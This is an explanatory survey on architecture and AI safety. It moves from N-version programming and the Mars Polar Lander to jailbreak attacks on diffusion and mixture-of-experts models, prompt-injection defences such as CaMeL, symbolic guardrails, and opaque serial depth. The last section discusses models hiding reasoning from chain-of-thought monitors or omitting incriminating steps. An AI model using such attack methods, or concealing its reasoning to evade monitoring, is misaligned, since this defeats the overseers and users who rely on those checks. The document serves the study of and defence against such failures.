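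The students had made similar mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of angles when they should have compared the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Several forgot, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, that the angle could be either 0 or 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson attribute these errors to gaps in the students' mathematics, not to the specification.

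They suggest that some parts of a problem may simply be harder for everyone. That would be enough to produce the result, even among programmers who never communicate. Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on input $x$. Two versions both fail on it with probability $\theta(x)^2$, and the average over all inputs is

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta^2] = (\mathbb{E}[\theta])^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta).$$

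The first term is the rate of joint failure expected if versions failed independently, and the variance is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 1% of inputs each cause a tenth of programmers' versions to fail, and the rest cause no failures. On average, each version fails on one input in 1,000, and two versions fail together on one in 10,000, which is 100 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

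The experiment covered one small program, with versions of 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson conclude only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence calculation suggests, not that it is useless. Cost was the main obstacle to wider use, and *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have started experimenting with it again now that language models can write many versions cheaply. Versions written by one model could well share mistakes too, since they all come from the same training.

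### An accident without a broken part

Multiple versions offer no protection if the specification itself is wrong. Nancy Leveson later built a general theory of accidents around problems of this kind, which she set out in her 2011 book *Engineering a Safer World*. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999. The spacecraft sent no data during its descent, so investigators could only establish the most probable cause:

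1. Sensors in the landing legs would signal when the feet touched the ground, so that the software could turn off the descent engines.
2. The legs unfolded while the lander was still high above the surface, and the jolt set off a brief false signal.
3. The software stored the signal. At about 40 metres it began acting on the sensor data and concluded that the lander was on the ground.
4. It turned off the engines, and the lander fell the rest of the way.

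Leveson stresses that no part had failed. Engineers expected the legs to produce such noise, and the software responded to the signal as specified, but the designers had overlooked how the legs and the software would interact. In Jackson and Zave's terms, the specification relied on a false statement about the environment, that a signal from the legs meant contact with the ground. Twenty-seven versions of the software that followed this specification would all have turned off the engines.

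Leveson concludes that safety is a property of the whole system, and that it makes no sense to call a valve safe without knowing what plant it is in. Some writers now say the same of AI models. Leveson proposes writing down constraints that the whole system must obey, then giving each part, including the human operators, the information and authority needed to enforce them. One such constraint for the lander would be that its engines must keep running until it reaches the surface.

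One accident can't show how often interactions like this cause harm, but Bloomfield and Rushby likewise trace modern aircraft accidents to faulty safety requirements.

### Achieving a quality and defining it

A quality can emerge from a system's structure and still be specified without describing that structure. Leveson's constraint on the lander's engines doesn't mention leg sensors or software, and it would apply equally to a lander that measured its height by radar. The lander's design determined whether it obeyed the constraint but didn't affect what the constraint meant.

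Comparing structures also requires a standard that stays the same when the structure changes. Knight and Leveson could say that version 22 was less reliable than version 10 because they judged both by their outputs, and they didn't need to read either program to decide whether it had failed.

The Android figures are a less clear case. A memory-safety vulnerability is a fault in how a program uses memory, so the term applies to software in any language but not to an office of clerks. The phone owner's requirement, that strangers can't take over the phone, assumes less about how the system is built but is harder to measure. An attacker might violate it by exploiting a mistake in the permission system, which Rust's memory checks wouldn't catch. Google counts memory-safety bugs because they are a large and recognisable part of what worries the owner.

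Structure greatly affects what people can show about a program. Programmers could always require that C code never use memory it has released, but for a system the size of Android, testers could report only the violations they had found. Rust's compiler checks the same requirement for all possible runs of the safe code, so reviewers can concentrate on the unsafe 4%.

The N-version experiment shows the risk of relying on untested structural evidence. A rule requiring three independently written versions would have accepted versions 3, 8 and 20, even though they would have failed a limit of 300 failures per million tests that applied regardless of design. But enforcing that limit takes a million tests and a trustworthy reference program, while an inspector can check the first rule by counting the versions.

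## Experiments that hold the safety requirement fixed and change the AI architecture

Knight and Leveson could compare 27 programs because the same definition of failure applied to all of them. AI researchers have made similar comparisons by applying familiar requirements to new kinds of system. The two most common requirements are that a model should decline harmful requests and that an assistant should not obey instructions hidden in the data it reads. Neither requirement refers to a particular design. Studies have mostly varied the network architecture when testing the first and the system architecture when testing the second.

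### Diffusion language models

Most language models are *autoregressive*, which means that they write from left to right and settle each token before choosing the next. A *diffusion language model* works on the whole response at once:

1. The response starts as a row of blanks, for example 128 of them.
2. The network reads the prompt and the whole row, and estimates which token belongs in each blank.
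3. The program fills some of the blanks, often the ones where the network is most confident, and leaves the others empty.
4. The network runs again with the new tokens in view, and the cycle repeats until no blanks remain.

Each cycle is a *denoising step*. Developers train the network by blanking out a random share of the tokens in existing text and having it restore them. Most of the safety experiments use two open models, LLaDA, with about eight billion weights, and Dream, with about seven billion.

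The order in which a model generates tokens matters because safety training of autoregressive models mostly affects the first few tokens of a response. A response that opens with a refusal tends to remain a refusal, so attackers try to make the model open by agreeing. A diffusion model can finalize later tokens before the first ones.

In *Where to Start Alignment?*, Xie, Song and Luo (2025) forced a short phrase into LLaDA's responses to 100 harmful questions, at one of five positions from the first token to the 160th, and let the model fill in the rest. The later the phrase, the more often the response was harmful. When the phrase came at the start, the model often agreed briefly and then went back to refusing. It might also open with a refusal when the phrase was in the middle, but then write harmful text that fitted the phrase.

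An attacker who controls only the prompt has trouble making a chosen phrase appear in the middle of the response. Even with an optimisation method that used the model's internals, Xie and colleagues got the phrase to appear at the first token in 33% of attempts and at the thirtieth in only 2%. They attribute this to LLaDA's tendency to fill blanks roughly from left to right, although its design doesn't require that order.

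Their training method, MOSA, exploits this difference. It rewards the model for placing a refusal, followed by an end-of-text token, somewhere between the 20th and 60th tokens of its response to a harmful question. For comparison, they trained a second copy of LLaDA in the same way but with the refusal at the start. They ran eight attacks based on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. On average, the attacks succeeded 73% of the time against the original model, 30% after first-token training and 7% after MOSA. Scores on a mathematics test fell slightly, from 69.8 to 67.4 after first-token training and 68.3 after MOSA.

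The two trained copies differ only in where the refusal goes, so the experiment is good evidence that the refusal's position matters in LLaDA. It is weaker evidence about architecture because it did not include an autoregressive model trained in the same two ways. A refusal in the middle might help such a model too.

Later work also disputes that the middle matters most. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Positions*, inserted the same agreeing phrase at different points in a 128-token response before the model began filling blanks. The share of harmful responses was as follows:

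| Position of the phrase | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| No phrase | 1% | 2% |
| At the start | 94% | 74% |
| An eighth of the way through | 72% | 32% |
| A quarter of the way through | 51% | 20% |
| Halfway | 38% | 5% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 30% | 5% |

This is the reverse of the earlier pattern. One likely reason is that Xie and colleagues changed the wording along with the position. At the start they used phrases that express agreement, and in the middle they used phrases that continue a set of instructions. That doesn't explain why harm kept rising across the middle positions, where they used only one type of phrase, so the disagreement remains partly unexplained.

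Wang and colleagues argue that safety depends on when a model fixes a token as well as on the token's position. When the diffusion models LLaDA and Dream refuse, refusal words usually become the leading candidates within the first 8% of denoising steps. In 98% of LLaDA's unsafe answers, a refusal word was at some point the leading candidate for a position near the start, but the model fixed one in only 4%. In the rest, other words overtook it before the position was filled. The researchers therefore changed the decoding program to fill a position once a refusal word has led there for several steps, which requires no retraining. This cut the success rate of an attack designed for diffusion models from 41% to 34% on LLaDA and from 27% to 13% on Dream. The method cannot be used on an autoregressive model, which chooses each token in a single step.

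Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *A2D*, tried to make the order irrelevant. They take a harmful response, blank out a random share of its tokens, and train the model to put an end-of-text token in every blank. With safe responses, the model learns to restore the original words as usual. Because the blanks fall anywhere, the model learns to stop at any position and any stage. The comparison with ordinary refusal training, averaged over five attacks, gives these success rates:

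| Model | Before extra training | Ordinary refusal training | A2D |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 60% | 52% | 7% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 58% | 50% | 9% |
| Dream | 40% | 36% | 3% |

Ordinary refusal training did worst against an attack that supplies part of the response in advance and leaves gaps for the model to fill. On LLaDA, that attack succeeded 83% of the time before training, 80% after ordinary refusal training and 1% after A2D. A2D's gain held when Jeung and colleagues changed the order in which the model filled the gaps, including right to left and at random.

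One older method, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse responses, didn't fail as badly. It brought LLaDA's average down to 22%, though it helped LLaDA-1.5 much less. With A2D, LLaDA's rate of helpful answers to long, harmless prompts that look dangerous fell from 56% to 47%, while LLaDA-1.5's rose from 46% to 54%.

All three groups used the same requirement but measured it differently. Jeung and colleagues report that the gap-filling attack succeeded against LLaDA on 82% of the questions in the StrongREJECT set, while Wang and colleagues report 9% for the same model, attack and questions. The teams must have run the attack or judged the responses differently. The requirement "decline harmful requests" doesn't assume a particular design, but it also doesn't define "harmful" or "decline", so each group used its own judge, usually another language model, to decide what counted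 as either. Success rates can therefore be compared only within a study.

### Mixture-of-experts models

In an ordinary, or *dense*, transformer, every token passes through all of the network's weights. A *mixture-of-experts* model has several alternative blocks of weights in each layer, called experts, and a small *router* that picks a few of them for each token. This lets developers build larger models without a matching rise in the computation per token. OLMoE has 64 experts per layer and uses eight for each token, while Mixtral has eight and uses two.

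Routing also gives safety training a second way to succeed. Training can change how an expert responds to a harmful request, or it can change the router so that the request goes to experts that already refuse. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the second outcome an alignment shortcut, because the experts that produced the harmful answers are unchanged.

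They tested for the shortcut by restoring the old routes. First they recorded which experts the original OLMoE used while reading a set of attack prompts. Then they forced the safety-trained models to use those same experts while reading the same prompts. If training had repaired the experts themselves, the models should have stayed safe. The table shows the share of harmless responses for three families of attack, comparing training of all the weights with a method that Liang and colleagues designed, RASA:

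| Attack | Original model | All weights trained | The same, with old routes | RASA | The same, with old routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 47% | 99% | 61% | 100% | 94% |
| Second | 10% | 100% | 54% | 100% | 96% |
| Third | 24% | 100% | 55% | 100% | 96% |

RASA alternates between two stages. It starts from pairs of prompts with the same harmful purpose, a plain version that the model refuses and an attack that gets past its defences. The experts that are more active on the successful attacks are the likely cause of the failures. RASA freezes the router and trains only those experts, about 10 to 15% of each layer, to refuse. It then freezes the experts and trains the router to send attack prompts along the same routes as the plain versions.

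The restoration test somewhat favours RASA because RASA keeps the routes close to the original ones, so restoring them changes less. Two other experiments support the claim about experts more directly. Putting the old weights back into the repaired experts cut harmless responses from 100% to 31%, while doing the same to an equal number of randomly chosen experts cut them only to 92%. Copying only the repaired experts into the original model raised its rate of harmless responses from 10% to 74%.

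The shortcut matters because attackers can influence the routes. Liang and colleagues built an attack that tries to steer around the repaired experts. It succeeded 85% of the time against the original OLMoE, 60% after training all the weights, and 12% after RASA. The two trained models would have scored nearly the same on a black-box test with the three earlier attacks. The weakness left by training all the weights showed up only in an attack designed by researchers who knew the network had a router.

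RASA's results also depend heavily on the attacks used in training. Results on unseen attacks were mixed for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the second model tested, although the paper reports that protection spreads to such attacks. After training on the third attack alone, that model gave harmless responses to 0% of the first attack's prompts and 6% of the second's. Training on all three attacks gave 100% on each, but raised the rate at which the model refused harmless questions from 5% to 24%. Against an adaptive attacker who spreads a request over several conversation turns, an extended version of RASA reached only 45 to 55%. The paper includes no tests of the largest mixture-of-experts models.

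### Why model families are hard to compare

A broader approach is to test many finished models and look for patterns. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) tested 32 open models from 13 families, released between September 2023 and December 2025. They used five sets of harmful requests, 56 published attack techniques and about 4.6 million queries. The three safest models, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B, are all mixture-of-experts models that write out reasoning before they answer.

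It would be a mistake to credit the mixture-of-experts design for the safety of the two GPT-OSS models, because OpenAI built both and their safety might come from its training methods. Each developer chooses an architecture, training data and a safety procedure together, so models that differ in one usually differ in all three. Li and colleagues say that the effect of the mixture-of-experts design remains unclear for this reason. They also conclude that reasoning and training matter more than architecture, but their data support this only loosely, because the same confounding affects every factor they compare.

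Some comparisons inside the study separate the factors better:

- *Similar architecture, different training.* DeepSeek took a Llama model with 70 billion weights and trained it further on reasoning examples from a larger model. Under one type of attack, harmful responses to AdvBench requests rose from 7.9% to 58.6%.
- *Same developer and generation, different architecture.* On another set of requests, the dense Qwen3-32B gave harmful responses 7.0% of the time with reasoning switched off, and the mixture-of-experts Qwen3-30B-A3B 6.5%.
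- *Dense models ahead of mixtures.* The dense Gemma-3-27B was safer overall than several larger mixture-of-experts models, including GLM-4.5-Air.

Comparing one pair of Qwen models provides little evidence, since the developer may have trained them differently. But training alone can clearly change safety greatly without any change to the architecture.

The study also shows that a fixed requirement can cover more of one design's output than another's. Li and colleagues count a response as unsafe if either the written reasoning or the final answer is unsafe. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B fails 21.9% of the time by this rule, but only 13.3% of its final answers are unsafe. A model that writes no reasoning can fail only through its final answer. Reasoning therefore makes Qwen3-32B three times as unsafe if the requirement covers everything the model writes, but about twice as unsafe if it covers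 only what the user is meant to read.

Even with the weights fixed, the software around a model can matter more than any of the differences above. Without any attack, DeepSeek V3.2 gave harmful responses to 1.7% of AdvBench requests through an interface for continuing a chat, and to 40.6% through one for filling gaps in a text.

### Separating instructions from data

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in material an AI system will read, such as a web page or a stranger's message to the email assistant.

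Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed CaMeL (2025) to prevent such attacks through system architecture. It combines two ideas, which *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes as a split between two language models and a set of labels on data. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send a contract to the address in a lawyer's latest email:

1. A *privileged* model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the contract there.
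2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program. To extract the address, it hands the email to a *quarantined* model that has no tools and can only return a value.
3. The interpreter labels the address with its source and keeps the label attached as the value moves through the program.
4. Before the contract goes out, the interpreter checks the labels against a written policy, which might allow contracts to go only to addresses the user has approved.

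A hostile email cannot add a step, because the privileged model never reads it. It might still cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's address, which the check in step 4 is meant to catch. Neither protection depends on the network architecture of the two models or on how well their developers trained them to ignore injected instructions.

The strength of the guarantee depends on the details of the interpreter. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal study of such defences, notes that CaMeL's designers argued from its design that it was secure, but did not prove it. The study shows that a system split between two models but without labels still leaks information through corrupted answers, and that adding labels does not stop leaks if the labels track data flow but not control flow. For example, a program might read a private file and then send one of two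 fixed messages depending on the contents. The choice of message reveals information about the contents even though neither message includes any data from the file. This breaks noninterference in the same way as Feather's example of a secret sent by a choice of route.

An earlier test had found the same weak points in running software. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated email, banking and travel tasks, to test attacks that plant false data. The attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time with no defence. CaMeL's split between models reduced this to 25.0%. Adding labels and policies reduced it only slightly further, to 23.1%, because the software sometimes lost the labels. A strict version that also tracked control flow reduced it to 0%. All three versions would satisfy a rule that only required developers to separate instructions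 from data.

Reports differ on how much CaMeL reduces an assistant's usefulness. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the loss on AgentDojo as comparatively modest and expects it to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which reran CaMeL with newer models, reports that turning on the policy checks blocked every attack but made usefulness collapse. With the checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one of the models. CaMeL was also much slower than lighter defences in tests reported in *ToolFence* (2026). A developer who wants the guarantee may therefore have to accept an assistant that finishes fewer tasks or takes longer.

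*CaMeLoT* points out that CaMeL checks its policies one step at a time and has no natural way to state liveness properties, such as a promise that the assistant will eventually report back. In some cases, the requirement itself doesn't settle what the assistant should do. One AgentDojo task tells the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. If an attacker has written the file, the assistant must either violate "do not obey instructions hidden in data" or disobey the user. *The LLMbda Calculus* finds that four independently designed defences all had trouble with the same few cases of this sort, and concludes that the cause is a limit of the general approach rather than a flaw in any one design. A better interpreter would not resolve these cases, because somebody first has to decide what the user meant to authorise.

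### Simple checks on an agent's actions

Many safety rules for assistants are much narrower than a ban on prompt injection, and ordinary code can enforce them. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) calls such code *symbolic guardrails*, in contrast to guardrails that rely on a second language model's judgment. The paper examines whether researchers write requirements that code could enforce, how many of those requirements code can enforce in practice, and how enforcing them this way affects the assistant's usefulness.

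Existing tests offer few safety requirements to borrow. Of 80 benchmarks for the security and safety of AI agents, 49 gave the agent no safety requirement and expected it to follow unstated common sense. Another 19 gave only broad goals, such as refusing anything unsafe, without defining "unsafe". Seven stated checkable requirements, and five were unclear.

When Hong and colleagues tried to infer the missing rules from the test cases, they found contradictions. To pass one benchmark, an agent must reject a question about whether a sales lead is qualified, as a breach of privacy, but answer a nearly identical question in another task, so no single rule fits both.

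The five benchmarks with rules for the agent as a whole all concern agents with a narrow job, such as changing airline bookings, so the possible actions are easy to list. This supports Bloomfield and Rushby's complaint about general-purpose models, whose developers don't know the environment in advance. The narrow job also means that an airline agent's checkable rules refer to tickets, refunds and flights. These rules don't depend on how the agent works, but they have little application outside the airline's business.

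For the second part, the researchers took the rules from two of these benchmarks, one for an airline agent and one for a voice assistant in a car. They generated a third set, for a medical records assistant, mostly with language models. Symbolic guardrails could enforce 93 of the 126 relevant requirements (74%), including 59 of the 69 from the existing benchmarks and 34 of the 57 from the medical set. Nearly all of the 93 needed only simple mechanisms, such as checking that a ticket belongs to the customer before cancelling it, or asking for confirmation with a fixed message. Five needed rules about the order of events or the flow of information, which much recent research focuses on.

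The remaining requirements mostly concern language and judgement, such as keeping a neutral tone or not inventing facts. Some can be enforced if they are reworded. For example, the airline agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Code can enforce this rule because it replaces the original requirement with a different one that is easier to check. The new rule would turn away a customer who asked for "some money back", and it wouldn't stop the agent from promising a payment in conversation.

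Finally, they ran agents with and without the guardrails. In both cases the agents' instructions included the full set of rules.

| Agent and model | Tasks with a violation, no guardrails | Tasks completed, no guardrails | Tasks completed, with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

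With guardrails, violations of the enforceable rules fall to zero because the code rejects any action that breaks one. Usefulness also rose. The gains in the last two rows are statistically significant, but those for the airline agent could be chance. Usefulness probably rose because a rejected action comes with an error message, and the agent then tries something permitted.

In the airline rows, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut violations from 52% to 20%, while adding the same few checks to the system eliminated them for both models. Stronger models may further reduce the violation rate without checks, but an airline would still have only a measured rate for the model, whereas it would have a proof for the code.

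That proof holds only if the model supplies the correct customer identity. To check who owns a ticket, the guardrail compares the owner's identity with the customer identity that the model supplies, so a stranger who got the model to supply the owner's identity would pass the check. To prevent this, the system would have to take the customer's identity from the login instead.

### What carries over to a new model

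The requirement "decline harmful requests" needed no rewording when researchers moved from autoregressive to diffusion models, or from dense networks to mixtures of experts, but the training had to change. Standard refusal training left diffusion models open to attacks that exploit blanks in a response, and training all the weights of a mixture left some of the harmful experts in place. The new training methods depend on features that other designs lack, such as blanks and routers. They also reduced failures without ruling them out. A2D scored 0% for one attack on Dream in testing, but another attack could succeed more often.

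The guarantees came from conventional code around the model, and they covered a different kind of requirement from refusing harmful requests. Code can check whether an email is about to go to an unapproved address, but whether a paragraph about chemistry is harmful depends on its meaning, and so far the practical way to judge meaning is to use another trained model. A developer who wraps a diffusion model in CaMeL's interpreter would gain protection against injected actions but would still need diffusion-specific training to make the model refuse harmful requests.

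Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose a way to combine the two kinds of evidence. Each layer of a system gets a contract, which states what the layer assumes and what it guarantees with what probability. One layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption. In their example, a carer asks a robot to visit three residents:

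- The *user layer* checks the plan against the carer's instructions and the home's policies before the robot looks at the world. It rejects a plan that enters a room during rest hours.
- The *operational layer* uses sensor data to decide whether the robot may act under present conditions. It blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way.
- The *functional layer* controls movement from moment to moment, for instance by limiting the force of the arm as it hands over a glass of water.

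If the three guarantees hold with probabilities $p_U$, $p_O$ and $p_F$, then

$$\Pr(\text{safe}) \ge p_U + p_O + p_F - 2,$$

whether or not the layers fail independently. With 0.99 for each, the system is safe at least 97% of the time. Shared mistakes, which ruined the N-version programs, are less of a problem here. The layers are not backups for each other and all three must succeed, so failures that coincide spoil fewer runs than failures that occur separately. If all three always failed together, the system would be safe 99% of the time.

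Bensalem and colleagues claim that safe agents require at least three layers because the facts each layer needs become available at different times. Their argument shows that some checks must wait for sensor data and others for the movement itself. It is less convincing as a rule that safe agents need three separate layers, since they accept that one component could carry out all three stages internally, and an assistant that only handles email controls no physical movement. The paper is a position statement and reports no experiment.

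Bensalem and colleagues do state, however, that the contracts still apply when a developer replaces the language model, because the contracts don't refer to the network. The developer has to estimate the probabilities again from new runs. Showing with 95% confidence that a success probability is at least 99% takes about 300 independent runs without a failure. Bensalem and colleagues warn that the steps of an agent's run depend on one another, so formulas for independent samples don't directly apply, and they list a suitable estimation method as an open problem.

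## Opaque serial depth: measuring how much reasoning an architecture can hide

Developers also try to prevent harm by monitoring a model's chain of thought for signs of a dangerous plan. This works only if the model does its planning in writing, and the architecture affects whether it needs to write in order to plan. *Opaque serial depth* measures how many steps in a row a model can compute without producing anything people can read. It is probably the clearest attempt to define an architectural safety property in terms that apply to any design.

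### Why a transformer writes out long reasoning

One pass through a transformer allows only a limited number of serial steps, where each step needs the result of the one before, because information can't move back down through the layers. In a model with 60 layers, layer 10 can use what the first nine layers computed for the current token and all earlier ones, but nothing from layer 11 or above, even for earlier tokens. A longer chain of steps has to continue through a written token, which goes back in at layer 1.

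Some long calculations fit into a single pass because many of their steps can happen at the same time. A network can add 1,000 numbers in ten rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on. Scrambling a number 1,000 times by a complicated rule seems to have no such shortcut, because each round starts from the previous round's result.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) concludes that for sufficiently difficult tasks a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and adds that people can understand this text by default. The first claim follows from the architecture, but the second depends on training. Models tend to use words as people do because they learn to predict human writing, but the architecture doesn't stop them from giving ordinary words private meanings.

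Korbak and colleagues also distinguish reasoning that a model has to write down from reasoning that it merely tends to write down. The tendency could disappear under different training, or if the model learned that someone was monitoring it. A model has to write down its reasoning only when the reasoning is long, so a harmful act that takes little thought might not show up in the text. On a harder task, the model could write down the harmless steps and leave out the incriminating ones. The researchers think that many of the most severe harms, such as sabotage that has to escape detection, probably require extended planning, but they leave the question open.

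### Counting the steps

The obvious way to measure depth is to count layers, but developers don't agree on what a layer is, and some layers do more than others. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, use a measure from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need. A *circuit* breaks a calculation down into simple operations called gates. Wires carry numbers from one gate to the next, and never in a loop. They allow two kinds of gate:

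- an operation on two numbers that can be grouped in any order, such as addition, multiplication or taking the larger;
- a function of one number, made up of smooth pieces.

The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. Gates that work side by side add no depth, so adding $n$ numbers takes a depth of $\log_2 n$, rounded up.

Many different circuits can compute the same function. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore define the depth of a network $f_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights, as that of the shallowest circuit that does the same job:

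$$\text{Depth}(f_\theta) = \min_{C} \; \max_{P \text{ in } C} \; \text{Length}(P).$$

Here $P$ is a path, and $C$ is any circuit whose size is at most polynomial in the number of weights. Without a size limit, a huge table of stored answers could replace a network of almost any depth.

They illustrate the calculation with a small network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden layer feeds into a ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero.

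| Part | Operations | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | Multiply by a weight (1), ReLU (1) | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | Multiply (1), add four numbers (2), ReLU (1) | 4 |
| Output | Multiply (1), add four numbers (2) | 3 |

The total is 9, but this is only an upper bound. Because the network turns one number into one number, its graph is a series of straight lines joined end to end. The rules allow any such function as a single gate, so the true depth is 1. A language model has far too many inputs to be reduced to one gate this way, and finding its shallowest circuit is probably intractable, so researchers report the depth of the shallowest circuit they have found.

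To turn depth into *opaque* depth, someone marks certain points in the computation as interpretable, meaning that people can read what is there. The prompt and the final output always count. The value at each marked point $u$ is then a function $f^u$ of the nearest marked points before it, and the opaque serial depth is

$$\max_u \; \text{Depth}(f^u).$$

In an ordinary transformer every written token is a marked point, so the count restarts each time the model writes one. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning can perform a very long calculation, but its opaque serial depth is still that of a single pass through the layers.

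For Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, Brown-Cohen and colleagues did the calculation by hand. In 22 of its 26 layers, attention looks back over at most 512 tokens, and each of these layers adds 169 to the depth. The other four look back over the whole text, up to 32,768 tokens, and add 181 each. With 48 more for the input and output stages, the total is

$$22 \times 169 + 4 \times 181 + 48 = 4{,}490.$$

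The largest model in the family, Gemma 3 27B, has an opaque serial depth of 11,662. It has about 27 times as many weights but only 2.6 times the depth, because much of its extra size comes from wider layers. An automatic tool that reads the model's code can estimate the depth within seconds, though its estimates are about 28% too high for these models.

### How depth grows in other architectures

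The same definition gives very different results for designs where information can travel by other routes. In the table, $L$ is the number of layers, $T$ the number of tokens, $D$ the number of values representing each token, and $T_{\text{cot}}$ the number of unwritten reasoning steps. The last column ignores constant factors.

| Architecture | Routes that avoid readable text | Growth of opaque serial depth |
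|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Up through the layers | $L(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Recurrent network | Up through the layers, and along from token to token | $(L + T)\log D$ |
| Latent reasoning | From the top layer back to the bottom, once per step | $L\,T_{\text{cot}}(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Opaque memory | From one conversation to later ones | No limit set by $L$, $T$ or $D$ |

Doubling the length of a text adds one step to each of a transformer's longest sums. In a recurrent network, doubling the length of a long text nearly doubles the depth, because each token's internal state depends on the previous one's.

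*Latent reasoning* removes the written steps. In COCONUT, a method from Meta, the model feeds the numbers from its last layer back into the first without choosing a token. If nobody can interpret those numbers, 1,000 such steps count as one continuous opaque computation.

Memory can similarly lengthen the chain of hidden reasoning if a model stores internal numbers between conversations. In each conversation, the model can retrieve an earlier result, work on it and store the new version, so the chain can keep growing for as long as people use the system. A model that keeps its notes in plain text doesn't have this problem.

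### Rules for what counts as readable

All these figures depend on which points someone marks as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest deciding either by testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the information at a point, or by considering what training optimised that point to do. If training mainly rewarded imitation of human text, the contents are likely to be readable, but this argument weakens as training relies more on other rewards. They acknowledge that both methods involve judgement.

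Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, try to leave less to judgement. Their paper comes from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that has proposed opaque serial depth as the baseline measure for companies' disclosures about architecture. They call a point *natural-language-rooted* if it meets these conditions:

1. The model's initial training taught it to produce human-understandable material at that point, such as text, code or images.
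2. The point can output only tokens that got their meanings from that training, apart from a few with a known purpose, such as an end-of-text marker.
3. The developer has not modified the model to treat those tokens as some other kind of data.

They also stress that these conditions limit how the network can be trained. Training normally adjusts weights by sending an error signal backwards through the network, but the signal from later computation must not pass back through the marked point. If it did, it could reshape the contents there into whatever helps the next stage, whether or not people can read them.

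The longest path between such points is the model's *NLS depth*, short for "natural-language-rooted node-separated depth". Sheffield and colleagues also change the gates. Theirs can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, and a circuit may contain up to $10^{26}$ of them. For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, width $d$ and a maximum text length of $S$ tokens, they give the approximation

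$$\text{NLS depth} \approx L\,(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17),$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding up. Most of this comes from long sums. Each layer has three sums over about $d$ numbers and one over about $4d$. Attention also adds up contributions from as many as $S$ tokens, and compares tokens using lists of about 128 numbers, which takes a depth of 7. The 17 consists of that 7, another 2 for the sum that is four times as long, and 8 for everything else.

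Take a model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and texts of up to 131,072 tokens. The logarithms are 13 and 17, so the depth is

$$60 \times (4 \times 13 + 17 + 17) = 60 \times 86 = 5{,}160.$$

Changing the design has these effects:

| Design | NLS depth |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 5,160 |
| Maximum text length doubled | 5,220 |
| Width doubled | 5,400 |
| Whole stack of layers looped four times before each token | 20,640 |
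| 1,000 latent reasoning steps without looping | About 5.2 million |

Ordinary scaling therefore increases depth slowly. Sheffield and colleagues found that depth in open models has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of weights used per token. If that continues, and training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, they expect depth to rise by about 22% a year. At that rate, four loops would add as much depth as about seven years of scaling. None of the open models that reason in writing has an NLS depth above 17,000.

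Although Mamba, a type of language model, carries a hidden state from token to token like a recurrent network, its depth is only moderately higher than a comparable transformer's. This is because the definition takes the shallowest circuit that gives the same results, and Mamba's results can be computed mostly in parallel. A model that reasons in newly invented tokens has a high depth, even though it writes them out one at a time, because their meanings don't come from human text.

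Opaque serial depth also depends on what counts as part of the system. A group of AI agents that exchange messages in English has the depth of one agent's single pass, but if they exchange internal numbers, the chain of computation runs through all of them. Tools, people and ordinary training between conversations are outside the system. Counting that training would give every model an enormous depth. Sheffield and colleagues do count repeated updates that a model makes to its own weights while working on an answer, because the weights could carry hidden results from one step to the next.

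### One diffusion model, two depths

DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind released in 2026, shows how much can depend on the choice of marked points. It writes text in blocks of 256 tokens and revises each block in up to 48 steps. Like LLaDA and Dream, it passes tokens from one step to the next, but it also passes a list of numbers for each position. This list is a blend of the possible tokens, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each one.

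Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, used the automatic tool to calculate the depth under both assumptions:

| Model | Opaque serial depth | Compared with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B, an ordinary transformer with almost the same network | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if people can read the states between steps | 23,571 | 1.1 times |
| DiffusionGemma, if they can't | 608,016 | 28.6 times |

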